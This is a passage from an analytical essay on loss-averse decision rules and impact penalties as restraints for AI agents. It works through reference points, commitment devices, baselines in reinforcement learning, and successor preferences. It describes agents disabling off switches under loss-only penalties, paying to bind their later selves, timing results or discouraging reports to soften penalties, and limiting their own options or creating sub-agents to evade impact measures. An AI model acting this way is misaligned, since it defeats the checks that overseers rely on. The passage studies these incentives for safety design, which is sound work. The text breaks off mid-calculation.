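Kőszegi and Rabin defend the prediction as a description of people. They mention a prisoner who might be worse off with a small chance of release, because staying in prison would then be harder to bear. This disappointment may really harm a person, but an AI that acts on other people's welfare would be refusing a free chance to help them to avoid a bad score for itself.

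Masatlioglu and Raymond show that, with the gain-loss weight at 1, the agent always respects stochastic dominance if the loss weight is between 1 and 2, but sometimes violates it if the loss weight is above 2. (One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some.) They also show that the agent behaves as if it had no loss aversion but distorted the probabilities pessimistically. In the example, it treats the 25 percent chance of winning as if it were about −3 percent.

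A developer could therefore lower the loss weight from 2.5 to 2. The agent would then never refuse a free chance of a gain. It would still refuse the running gamble, because the gain-loss score of −75 would outweigh the ordinary value of 50.

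## Checking whether later choices defeat the agent's present plan

An agent that no trader can exploit may still refuse tomorrow to carry out the plan it prefers today. To see this, suppose the agent can take the gamble from the running example today and again tomorrow, and that nothing else changes welfare.

Judged from today's level, taking both gambles leads to a gain of 400 units a quarter of the time, a gain of 100 half the time and a loss of 200 a quarter of the time:

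0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 2.5 × (−200) = 100 + 50 − 125 = +25.

So the agent likes the pair, although it values a single gamble at −25. A win in one gamble more than covers a loss in the other, so the pair leaves the agent below its starting point only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a single gamble. The agent could also let its second choice depend on the first result, but it values every such plan less than the pair.

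| Plan, judged from today's level | Value |
|---|---|
| Refuse both gambles | 0 |
| Take today's gamble only | −25 |
| Take today's, and tomorrow's only after a win | 0 |
| Take today's, and tomorrow's only after a loss | 0 |
| Take both | +25 |

With a current-state reference, the agent will treat tomorrow's level as normal, whether that is 200 units up or 100 down. Tomorrow's gamble will then be worth −25 by itself, so the agent will refuse it after either a win or a loss. An agent with its reference fixed at today's level would accept it in both cases. After a win, it values continuing at 250 and stopping at 200. After a loss, it values continuing at −200 and stopping at −250.

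With the two-line value function, this kind of conflict always runs in the same direction. For any two changes a and b,

v(a + b) ≥ v(a) + v(b),

because a gain can cancel part of a loss before the loss weight applies. Let a be the change in welfare since the agent made its plan, and b the uncertain result of a new gamble. If the later agent accepts the gamble, the average of v(b) is at least zero. The average of v(a + b) is then at least v(a), so the earlier agent would have accepted too. As long as refusing would leave welfare where it is, the agent may later refuse a gamble that its plan called for, but it won't take one that it earlier wanted to refuse at that point. If a restraint has to be inconsistent, this is the better way round. But the agent may try to do something about it in advance.

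### Naive, foresighted and resolute agents

*Physics of risk and uncertainty in quantum decision making* (2008) quotes the economist Robert Strotz's classic statement of the problem: "the optimal plan of the present moment is generally one which is not obeyed". An agent's response depends on whether it foresees the conflict and whether it can commit itself to its present plan.

A naive agent doesn't foresee that it will refuse tomorrow's gamble, so it takes today's expecting to take both. When it then refuses tomorrow's, it ends up following the plan it ranked last. This raises average welfare by 50 units but undermines the agent's caution, because anyone can get it to take one gamble it would normally refuse by promising it a second.

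A foresighted agent works backwards. It knows that it will refuse tomorrow's gamble, so today it is choosing between −25 and zero, and it refuses today's gamble too. It behaves just like an agent that considers only the gamble in front of it. It also gives up an average gain of 100 units of welfare, which was worth the risk by its own present standard.

Working backwards requires a last decision to start from, but the investors in *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time* (2020) can trade at every instant. Their plans conflict over time because they distort probabilities. The paper tests a strategy by changing it over one very short interval and leaving the rest alone. If no later self wants to depart from the strategy in this way, it is an equilibrium among the investor's successive selves. A foresighted investor who can't commit himself to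 a plan looks for such an equilibrium.

If the foresighted agent can bind itself, it will pay to do so. Suppose it pays a fee of c units to lock in both gambles, and judges the fee together with the results. The package is then worth

0.25 × (400 − c) + 0.5 × (100 − c) + 0.25 × 2.5 × (−200 − c) = 25 − 1.375c,

which is positive as long as c is below about 18.2. The agent would therefore give up as much as 18 units of welfare to stop its later self from being cautious. An AI might do this by signing a contract, by starting a project that nobody can halt, or by handing tomorrow's decision to a simpler program that always accepts. (Changing its own preferences would also work.) So foresight preserves the agent's caution only while the agent has no means of committing itself.

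The commitment must also be hard to undo. Once today's gamble has settled, the agent would pay up to 10 units to get out of tomorrow's. A trader can sell it the binding contract for 18 units and then sell it the release for another 10, so the agent pays 28 units to take one gamble that it would have refused even if it were free. An agent that foresaw the second sale would not have bought the contract.

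A resolute agent needs no contract, because it carries out its plan anyway. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) attributes this idea to the philosopher Edward McClennen. His agent sticks to its plan because of personal rules, even though it would choose differently if offered the remaining options afresh. In the example, it takes both gambles and gets the +25.

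The economist Mark Machina reached a similar position in 1989 by questioning what he called consequentialism, here the assumption that an agent should ignore everything except what can still happen. *A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2009) explains the supposed error as ignoring risk that the agent has already borne but that did not materialize. For example, an agent that has just won 200 units ran an equal chance of losing 100. If that risk still counts, the agent should judge tomorrow's gamble together with the one it has just won, rather than on its own. On this view, the agent would be mistaken to refuse the later gamble, and it does not override its preferences by continuing.

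A resolute two-line agent carries out today's plan by continuing to measure from today's level, so its reference point stays fixed for as long as the plan lasts. If the plan covers everything the agent will ever do, the reference point never moves, and the agent's caution about the running gamble disappears once welfare has moved more than 33 1/3 units from where it began. A developer who wants a resolute agent with lasting caution therefore needs a rule, which the agent can't stretch, for when one plan ends and another begins.

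### Scoring each period separately

Running-total scoring removes the conflict without requiring the agent to resolve to stick to its plan. Today's gamble scores −25 in today's period and tomorrow's scores −25 in the next, whether the agent judges them now or later. The pair is worth −50, so the agent plans to refuse both and then does, and it has no reason to pay for a binding contract.

This works because the scores simply add up. By tomorrow, the agent can no longer change today's score, and the sum that it still has to maximize is exactly the remaining part of the sum it was maximizing today. The agent is in fact an expected-utility maximizer, but its utility depends on the whole path of welfare and not only on where the path ends. With a loss weight of 2.5, the total is

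(final welfare − initial welfare) − 1.5 × (the sum of all falls from one period to the next).

The agent therefore wants welfare to end up high, but subtracts 1.5 for every unit of decline along the way. Taking the two gambles in separate periods raises final welfare by 100 units on average, but the declines along the way also total 100 units on average, so the plan scores 100 − 150 = −50.

The penalty depends on when results arrive. If both gambles settle in the same period, a win in one can offset a loss in the other before the agent records any fall. The average fall is only 50 units, and the score is 100 − 75 = +25. The agent would give up as many as 18 units to have both results arrive together instead of a day apart, although the timing makes no difference to anyone's final welfare. An AI that can delay a result, or time two risky projects to finish in the same accounting year, can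 avoid much of the restraint without breaking any rule.

Growth also offsets losses in the agent's evaluation, as it does under a current-state reference. The agent accepts the running gamble in any year when welfare would rise by more than 33 1/3 units without it. Since the AI's purpose is to raise welfare, such years may well be the norm.

Shorter periods would leave less room for bundling, but they would worsen a different problem. Suppose that welfare rises by 10 units one year and falls by 10 the next for a century, ending where it started. The 50 rises score 500 and the 50 falls score −1,250, for a total of −750, whereas constant welfare would score 0. The agent would therefore accept a permanent drop of 299 units to prevent the fluctuation, because a single fall of that size scores −747.5.

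For the same reason, the agent would refuse to provide a temporary benefit. A programme that raises welfare by 10 units for a year and then ends scores 10 − 25 = −15. People have a better year and are no worse off afterwards, but the agent would prefer that the programme had never begun. An AI with these values would therefore have a constant motive to interfere with harmless rises and falls in welfare, even though the rule was meant to restrain it.

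No choice of period solves both problems. If the agent scored welfare every two years, it would count no loss from the cycle, but two gambles taken a year apart could offset each other. Dividing a period into shorter ones never reduces the sum of the falls, and usually increases it.

### When news counts as a gain or a loss

Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, study a relative of running-total scoring in which the person scores changes in beliefs. In each period t, utility is

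u(t) = m(c(t)) + Σ γ(t,τ) × N(new beliefs about τ, compared with old beliefs about τ),

where the sum runs over the present period and all later ones. The first term is the ordinary value of what the person consumes now. N is the gain or loss from news about consumption in period τ, with bad news weighing more than good news, and γ is the weight on that news. News about the present has a weight of 1, and news about more distant periods has a weight that is no larger. The person maximizes the sum of these utilities from the current period onwards.

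Kőszegi and Rabin measure the gain or loss from news by comparing the outcomes a person expected before with those she expects now, matching worst with worst and so on up to the best. Suppose she expected an even chance of 0 or 100 minutes with the actor Johnny Depp, and now expects an even chance of 20 or 80. She gains 20 minutes in the worse outcome and loses 20 in the better one.

This gives her a reason to avoid frequent updates. Suppose our agent has already committed to running both gambles, and consider only its score for news, with early news counting in full. If it learns both results at once, the news scores −168.75 on average. If it learns them one after the other, each result averages −112.5, for a total of −225. The results are the same either way, but learning them separately exposes the agent to bad news that the next result may reverse. Kőszegi and Rabin relate this to experiments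 in which people value an asset less if they will receive more interim information about its returns. An AI with the same preference would have a motive to look at its results less often, or to discourage interim reports on a risky project. If early news has less weight, the agent also has an opposing motive to get the same information sooner.

Adding up scores doesn't guarantee consistency here, as Kőszegi and Rabin show with a consumer who divides her wealth between two periods. Suppose her best plan is to consume equal amounts in both. When the first period comes, she can surprise herself by consuming one extra unit now and one less later. With a loss weight of 2.5, the pleasant surprise adds 1 and the bad news about the future subtracts 2.5γ. She gains from the change if γ is below 0.4, so she abandons the equal plan unless something binds her to it. If she had planned the extra unit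 from the start, it would have brought no surprise and so no gain.

The ordinary running-total agent can't do this, because its reference point is last period's actual welfare, which it can't alter by changing its mind. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the reference point comes from the plan. As in their 2007 paper, the agent chooses only among plans that it will carry out. This makes it consistent, but it may consume more in the first period than it would under the best plan it could commit to.

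Uncertainty makes this overconsumption worse. If the consumer knows her wealth in advance, any departure from the plan clearly counts as a loss for the second period, which discourages her. If her wealth is uncertain, she already expects consumption to vary, so a departure is less clearly a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin find cases in which she overconsumes at every level of wealth under uncertainty, but would not overconsume at any of those levels if she had known it in advance. Their results assume that beliefs are rational and that the reference point adjusts fully to news by the next period.

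### Conflicts that come from distorted probabilities

Much of the literature on prospect theory over time concerns conflicts between plans and later choices that are not caused by a moving reference point. Barberis's model of a casino is the clearest case, because the gambler's reference point stays fixed at the wealth he had on entering. In each of up to five rounds, the casino offers him an even chance of winning or losing $10, and he can leave after any round.

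These bets have an average value of zero, so a loss-averse gambler refuses any one of them and also refuses a fixed series of five. But if he can leave early, and plans to stop as soon as he falls behind and continue while he is ahead, he faces a likely small loss and an unlikely large gain. In prospect theory, the gambler gives extra weight to unlikely extreme outcomes. His chance of winning all five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, but he treats it as about 9 percent under the weighting function that Barberis takes from Tversky and Kahneman, with their median estimate for it.

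If he wins the first four rounds, the chance of winning the fifth is one half, which he treats as about 44 percent. The prize that attracted him at the door no longer gets extra weight, and he leaves with his $40. The change is larger when he is losing. At the door, he gave extra weight to the unlikely heavy losses he would risk by playing on. Once he has started losing, those losses are no longer unlikely, and because his value curve flattens as losses grow, he prefers to gamble for a chance to get back to even.

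Barberis calculated the behaviour of three kinds of gambler for 8,000 combinations of curvature, probability weighting and loss weight. Naive gamblers enter the casino in 1,813 cases. In 1,021 of these, they plan to stop when losing and continue when winning, but always end up doing roughly the opposite. Foresighted gamblers who can't bind themselves enter in 753 cases, because they know what they would do once inside. Foresighted gamblers who can bind themselves enter in the same 1,813 cases as the naive ones, but keep to their plans. Barberis suggests that some people bind themselves by bringing a little cash and leaving their bank card at home.

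Barberis attributes the inconsistency entirely to probability weighting, and the fixed-reference argument supports him. Without the weighting, a gambler with a fixed reference maximizes the expectation of a single function of final wealth, so he keeps to his plans. Diminishing sensitivity may still make him reckless after losses, but his plan will already include that behavior. In the two-gamble example, by contrast, the agent uses the true probabilities, and the conflict comes entirely from the moving reference. The two causes also have opposite effects after a loss. Barberis's gambler keeps playing when he had planned to stop, while the two-line agent stops when it had planned to keep playing.

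Ebert and Strack's *Until the Bitter End* extends the casino result to a naive gambler who can stop at any instant and whose wealth moves continuously, possibly with a downward drift. They prove that he never stops. At every moment, he can plan to quit after either a small further loss or a much larger gain, and this plan looks better to him than leaving. When he reaches either point, he makes a new plan of the same kind. If the drift is negative and he has to leave when his money runs out, he almost certainly goes bankrupt.

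The proof needs small bets with a low chance of a relatively large gain, and a gambler whose probability weighting is strong compared with his loss aversion. If w(p) is the weight that he gives to a chance p of a gain, there must be some p for which

w(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp),

and a matching condition must hold for losses. Consider a 5 percent chance of winning 19 units against a 95 percent chance of losing 1, which is a fair bet. An agent with straight-line values, a loss weight of 2.5 and true probabilities values it at 0.95 − 2.375 = −1.425 and refuses. With the weighting estimated in 1992, the agent treats the 5 percent as about 13 percent and the 95 percent as about 85 percent. The bet is then worth about +0.38, and the agent accepts despite its loss weight.

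Ebert and Strack's result holds whether the reference point stays fixed or moves, as long as it doesn't depend on what the gambler expects to do in future. Changing from one such reference rule to another would therefore not protect him. Using true probabilities does, because when w(p) equals p, the condition fails for every loss weight above 1. A designer can therefore remove this problem completely by leaving out probability weighting, which an AI doesn't need.

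A naive gambler may also stop under other conditions. Barberis's gamblers sometimes stop because the bets in his casino are even, and near the end of the evening too few rounds remain to combine them into a lopsided gamble. When Ebert and Strack replaced the even bets with bets on a single number in roulette, a gambler with the 1992 estimates never stopped, however many rounds remained. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) reports that a naive gambler may stop voluntarily if he can also use randomized strategies, such as tossing a coin to decide when to leave. Ebert and Strack consider endless gambling an unrealistic prediction about people and treat it as a problem for the theory.

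### People who abandon their loss limits

People abandon their plans in roughly the way Barberis predicted. Heimer and colleagues studied 187,521 customers of an online brokerage that made them set a gain limit and a loss limit for each position they opened. The position would close when it reached either limit, but customers could change the limits later. Forty-six percent of them most often set the loss limit closer to the opening price than the gain limit, meaning that they planned to get out of losing positions early. But they most often moved the loss limit further away when a position lost money, and sold before reaching the gain limit when it made money.

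Traders may revise a limit because they have learned something about the market, so Heimer and colleagues also ran an experiment with known odds. They recruited 295 people online and divided them into three groups. One group could make a single fair bet of 50 cents. Another could make up to 26 such bets in a row and stop after any of them. The third could make the same series of bets but first had to set a gain limit and a loss limit that they could not change.

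Of those in the last group who chose to bet, 84 percent set a loss limit tighter than their gain limit. The average limits were about $4.20 for losses and $7.99 for gains. By contrast, people who bet without limits were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. Binding limits also raised the share of people willing to start betting by about 13 points, which suggests that some of them foresaw the conflict and valued the commitment.

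In a further test, 149 people set limits before learning whether the limits would bind. Of those who reached a limit that turned out to be non-binding, 80.7 percent went on to take more risk. Yet people were about as willing to start with non-binding limits as with binding ones. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". A non-binding limit can therefore be worse than none, because it may persuade people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

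Heimer and colleagues find that probability weighting combined with diminishing sensitivity explains the pattern best. They rule out simple loss aversion over combined bets, since combining bets with an average value of zero never makes them attractive to a loss-averse person. They also find that a model in which people fail to foresee changes in their reference point doesn't fit. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how an AI would behave if it had straight-line values, used true probabilities and took its current state as its reference point, even though such an agent also abandons plans.

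Earlier experiments by Alex Imas, who co-wrote the paper, come closer to that case. As Heimer and colleagues describe them, people took more risk after losses that existed only on paper, but less after losses they had settled. Imas's explanation is that settling a loss resets the reference point, while people combine a paper loss with the next bet and hope to win it back. If that is right, the rule for when a loss becomes final matters as much as the loss weight. A developer should then avoid letting the AI decide when its losses become final, since an agent that can delay settling a loss can also keep measuring from the level it had before the loss.

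## Checking penalties measured against a baseline in reinforcement learning

The loss-averse AI in these examples is hypothetical, but between 2018 and 2020 researchers built simple agents with similar caution. They trained the agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A reward usually leaves out most of what its designers care about. If a robot earns reward only for crossing a room quickly, it will break a vase in its way. An impact penalty discourages such side effects by reducing the agent's reward when it moves the world away from a baseline, so designers don't have to list the side effects.

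Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures the distance between the two states and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase, but a robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs.

The two-line value function has the same form, since

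v(x) = x − 1.5 × max(−x, 0).

The loss-averse agent earns the change in welfare, minus 1.5 for each unit by which welfare falls short of the reference point. It uses the reference point to judge how well things have gone, whereas the baseline in work on side effects only measures the agent's impact, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. The loss-averse agent's penalty also depends on people's welfare, while the best-known impact penalties depend on what the agent could still do.

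### Two measures of impact

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, is the average reduction in the agent's access to all possible states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

The sum runs over every state s, |S| is the number of states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the discounted version, R is 1 if the agent is already at s and shrinks with every step it would need to take. In the undiscounted version, R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching s, so only irreversible changes are penalized. Because of the "max", the penalty counts lost access to states but not gained access.

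Earlier methods based the penalty only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. Any irreversible act then brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase can break another ninety-nine without further penalty. Relative reachability avoids this because each broken vase makes more states unreachable, which increases the penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions that the agent never actually earns. It pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

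penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward of type i that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The agent maximizes

R(s, a) − β × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the task reward and the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, nothing), which stops the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards from mattering. These rewards don't have to describe anything the designers want. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated ones were enough to make the agent cautious. Their explanation is that breaking something useful tends to make many unrelated goals harder to achieve.

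This penalty covers increases in ability as well as reductions. If it were applied directly to welfare, it would defeat the purpose of the AI. With a strength of 1.5, a guaranteed gain of 200 units would count as 200 − (1.5 × 200) = −100, so the agent would refuse it.

### Three baselines

The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, so it works like a fixed reference. An agent with this baseline may interfere with changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible.

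The *initial-inaction* baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But with this baseline, the agent may undo its own good work. In another test, a vase was about to fall off the belt and break, and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. With many versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent would have been penalized at every later step for keeping it intact.

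A loss-averse welfare maximizer has no such motive, because it counts a rescue as a gain. But its past successes make it less cautious under this baseline, as they do under a fixed reference.

The *stepwise-inaction* baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each effect only once, so it gains nothing by undoing a rescue. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents using this baseline avoided both the interference and the undoing. They tested simple learning agents with a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing, and they present the results as a proof of concept.

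The stepwise baseline handles delayed harm poorly. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a switch will shut the agent down after two steps unless the agent disables it. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing for one step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1. With γ at 0.996, the value they used in their experiments, a comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250.

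The usual remedy is to compare two forecasts, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing for a long time, and one in which it does nothing throughout. The agent is then penalized for the broken vase when it puts the vase on the belt. But the penalty applies whether or not the vase eventually breaks, so it gives the agent no reason to go back and save the vase.

A loss-averse agent with a stepwise baseline may also leave damage it caused unrepaired. Suppose one of its earlier actions is about to lower welfare by 300 units, and the only available repair is the running gamble. An agent with the initial-inaction baseline counts the coming fall as a loss, so it attempts the repair, just as a current-state agent does when welfare is about to fall. The stepwise baseline already includes the fall, so an agent using it evaluates the repair as it would the running gamble on its own,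 and refuses.

| Baseline | The world it describes | Main bad incentive | Running gamble after the agent has raised welfare by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was when the agent began | Preventing changes that others cause | Accepts |
| Initial inaction | As it would be if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own useful effects | Accepts |
| Stepwise inaction | As it would be without the latest action | Leaving delayed harm in place | Refuses |

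The stepwise baseline does improve on running-total scoring in one respect. Suppose the agent scores each action by its effect on final welfare, and only its own gambles are uncertain. The scores then add up to

(final welfare − final welfare if it had never acted) − 1.5 × (the sum of the losses from its individual actions).

This sum excludes rises and falls that would happen anyway, so the agent has no incentive to smooth out harmless fluctuations. Scoring by a running total would give it that incentive.

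All inaction baselines depend on what happens when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. If welfare would fall by 300 units whenever the AI stopped working, keeping things going would likewise count as a gain of 300. That gain would outweigh a loss in the running gamble, so the agent would take the gamble, losing its caution just as people came to depend on the AI.

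A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such defaults are hard to define for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a 2021 proposal by Kosoy in which the baseline is an agent that always delegates to a human. This baseline seems more suitable for an AI with continuing duties, provided a competent human is available.

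### Penalizing only losses

Loss aversion, like relative reachability, adds extra weight only to reductions, which can give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. In one test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. Krakovna and colleagues found that with the initial-inaction baseline, penalizing only reductions led the agent to disable the switch, except when the penalty measured whether the agent could return to the baseline. The agent did not disable the switch when the penalty covered both increases and reductions.

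Turner and colleagues had explained why. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the agent can achieve almost nothing in the baseline. Avoiding shutdown then increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on reductions doesn't apply to increases. They therefore chose to penalize any change in what the agent can achieve. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this choice has a drawback too, because it can hinder changes that people want.

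A loss-averse AI that expects to do good has the same problem. If it believes welfare will be higher while it stays on, it counts disabling its off switch as a gain, so the extra weight it gives to losses doesn't apply. A developer would have to protect the switch with some other rule.

### The robot that blocks its own path

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a robot that can reduce its impact penalty by limiting what it can do later. The robot moves on a grid and earns a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button. It pays a penalty of the attainable-utility kind, with one auxiliary reward, p, for standing on a red button. It has no interest in the red button, but it pays whenever it changes how soon it could get there. Moving from n steps away to m steps away costs

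p × |γⁿ − γᵐ|.

The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps, passes within three steps of the red button and ends seven steps from it. The value of this route is rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷). A 46-step detour takes the robot 30 steps away from the red button and then back to a distance of seven. Its value is rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

Now suppose the robot can make itself unable to move south for the next 31 turns, without using a turn to do so. The red button lies to the south, so the robot could not reach it for 34 turns, whichever way it moved in the meantime. It receives a penalty of p(γ⁷ − γ³⁴) once. It can then walk directly to the blue button without further penalty, because no step changes how soon it could reach the red one. The table uses the illustrative values γ = 0.8, r = 400 and p = 100.

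| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| Long detour | 0 | 42 | −42 |
| Block southward moves, then take the direct route | 67 | 21 | 46 |

With these distances, the trick beats the direct route only if the robot discounts the future steeply enough, with γ below about 0.91. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 22 for blocking and less than 8 for the direct route. Penalizing only reductions would not remove the incentive at γ = 0.8, since the penalty would still be 30 for the direct route and 21 for blocking. Armstrong found a similar incentive with the starting-state and initial-inaction baselines.

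In the two-gamble example, the agent paid to stop its later self from refusing a gamble. This robot instead blocks moves it would never have made, and it gains only because the penalty depends on what it *could* do.

Armstrong confirmed this diagnosis in a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* The inconsistency comes from defining the penalty by what an optimizing agent could achieve, not from resetting the baseline at every turn. If a penalty depends only on the current state, the previous state and how the environment works, and not on the actions available to the agent, it is an ordinary reward function, and the agent has no reason to constrain its later choices. Running-total scoring meets this condition because it compares one period's actual welfare with the next. So does a stepwise penalty on welfare, if the forecasts assume that the agent really does nothing.

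Armstrong adds that such an agent is only "kinda" consistent. We could say that the robot has entered a state in which going south has the same effect as standing still, rather than that it has lost the action "go south". Its list of actions is then unchanged, and it counts as consistent because it has no incentive to change what its later self will do. But it will still put itself into that state to reduce the penalty. Armstrong concludes that being a reward maximizer is not enough to prevent this behaviour in practice.

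A reader questioned whether a robot could ever have a free action of this kind, outside the actions that its designers had modelled. If it did, the fault might lie in the model rather than the penalty. The reader also argued that the result depends on who calculates the penalty. The trick would fail if an outside system calculated the penalty as if the robot had never constrained itself. But if that system took the robot's commitments into account, the robot could promise always to follow the lowest-penalty policy that still achieves its goals. If the system treated the promise as binding, it would stop penalising the robot for what it could otherwise do. These replies narrow the problem, but a designer still has to decide which of an agent's limits on itself should count.

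An agent can also avoid such a penalty by creating another agent. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argues that the stepwise penalty then becomes ineffective, because the first agent can do nothing while the second pursues the goal. One objection is that forecasts can capture the second agent's later effects, so the first agent is penalized for them when it creates the second. Armstrong answers that this penalty may still be smaller than the penalty for any other useful action. He also finds that creating a second agent doesn't help if the penalty compares the state of the world, rather than the first agent's abilities, with the initial-inaction baseline. This is a reason to measure losses in welfare directly.

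### Caution about one's own difference

Even when a penalty measures welfare, an inaction baseline makes an agent cautious about the difference it makes rather than about how good the world will be. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues study this kind of caution in *On the desire to make a difference* (2024). They argue that a natural way of combining risk aversion with a desire to make a difference conflicts with benevolence, which they take to be, at bottom, a desire that the world be better. The combination leads to choices that violate stochastic dominance and to what they call collective defeat.

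The loss-averse agent shows both problems. Suppose that, if it does nothing, a coin toss will decide whether welfare ends at 0 or 100. If it acts, heads will give 110 instead of 0, and tails will give 10 instead of 100. Acting replaces an even chance of 0 or 100 with an even chance of 10 or 110, which is plainly better. But the agent counts its own effect as +110 or −90:

0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 2.5 × (−90) = −57.5.

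It refuses. An agent that measured total welfare from any fixed reference would accept.

To test for collective defeat, suppose two AIs face opposite versions of the running gamble. The first AI's project gains 200 units on heads and loses 100 on tails, and the second's does the reverse. Together the projects would raise welfare by 100 units for certain. Each AI values its own project at −25 and refuses it, even if it knows the other has accepted. A single agent with the stepwise baseline would also refuse both projects if it were offered them one after the other.

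Greaves, in her talk *On the desire to make a difference*, warns that trying to make a difference can go wrong unless people are careful, though she does not tell them to stop. *Better difference-making views* suggests several repairs. One is to compare the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and so on up to the best, much as Kőszegi and Rabin do for news. In the coin-toss example, acting then counts as a gain of 10 in both comparisons, so the agent accepts. It still refuses the running gamble when doing nothing has a certain result, so it keeps the caution its designers wanted.

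But sorting does not solve the problem of the two AIs. If the second has accepted, the first gets a certain 100 if it accepts and an even chance of −100 or 200 if it refuses. The sorted differences are +200 and −100, so it still refuses. The AIs would have to evaluate their projects jointly, and a developer can arrange that only for AIs under the same control.

### What has changed since 2025

Recent work has not settled on a better baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction and penalizes only negative effects, so its penalty is close in form to loss aversion. Researchers have made more changes to what the penalties measure and how strongly they apply.

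*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. The paper's approach first limits harm to the recipient of the agent's care, then lets the agent pursue its own objective within that limit. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures harm, but weighs it against benefit. The agent maximizes the outcome minus β times a harm rate, which compares its action with a reference action. The paper describes β as a risk-aversion factor. If the harm rate is the chance of leaving someone worse off, a loss of 10,000 units adds no more to the penalty than a loss of 100, and loss aversion would handle that case better.

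In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks five objectives so that the higher ones dominate, instead of trading harm off against reward as a loss weight or β does. Deference to humans, preserving access to the off switch, and low impact, measured by an extension of attainable utility preservation, all rank above the task reward. This ranking directly addresses the shutdown problem that a penalty on losses leaves open.

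One possible way to train caution into language models that use software tools is to use negative examples that discourage unnecessary tool calls. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested this and found that, in its setting, training with negative examples worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same positive examples.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address three limits of attainable utility preservation. The agent must work out how best to pursue each auxiliary reward, there is no principled way to set the penalty's strength, and there is no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller models. If those scores don't depend on what the agent could do later, Armstrong's robot would have nothing to gain by blocking its own path.

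Their method also adjusts the strength of the penalty after every action, by

new β = old β + η × (harm − α),

where harm lies between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm that the user will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 5 percent, one fully harmful action raises β by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays within the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. This suits small, frequent harms. It is much less suitable for a rare catastrophe, because β falls throughout the quiet period beforehand and rises only after the damage has occurred.

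## Predicting what the agent would change itself into

So far we have assumed that the agent can't change the preferences its developers gave it. An agent that can edit its preferences, or build a replacement for itself, could choose different ones. To predict its choice, we list the successors it could become or build, including an unchanged version of itself. We then work out what each would do in the situations ahead, and rank the results by the agent's present preferences. We use these even if a successor would rate its own results highly, because they are the preferences the agent has when it chooses.

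Suppose the agent has a current-state reference and knows it will be offered three gambles: the running gamble twice, then an even chance of gaining 2,000 units or losing 1,000. It also knows that it may refuse any of them and that nothing else changes welfare.

### Ranking four successors

If the agent changes nothing, it will refuse all three gambles. The last one will be worth 1,000 − 1,250 = −250 to it, whatever the level of welfare by then. So welfare will stay at today's level, which counts as zero.

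An expected-value maximizer accepts all three. If it wins the large gamble, it ends up 2,100 units ahead on average, and if it loses, 900 behind. The small gambles can't turn the large loss into a gain, so judged from today this successor is worth

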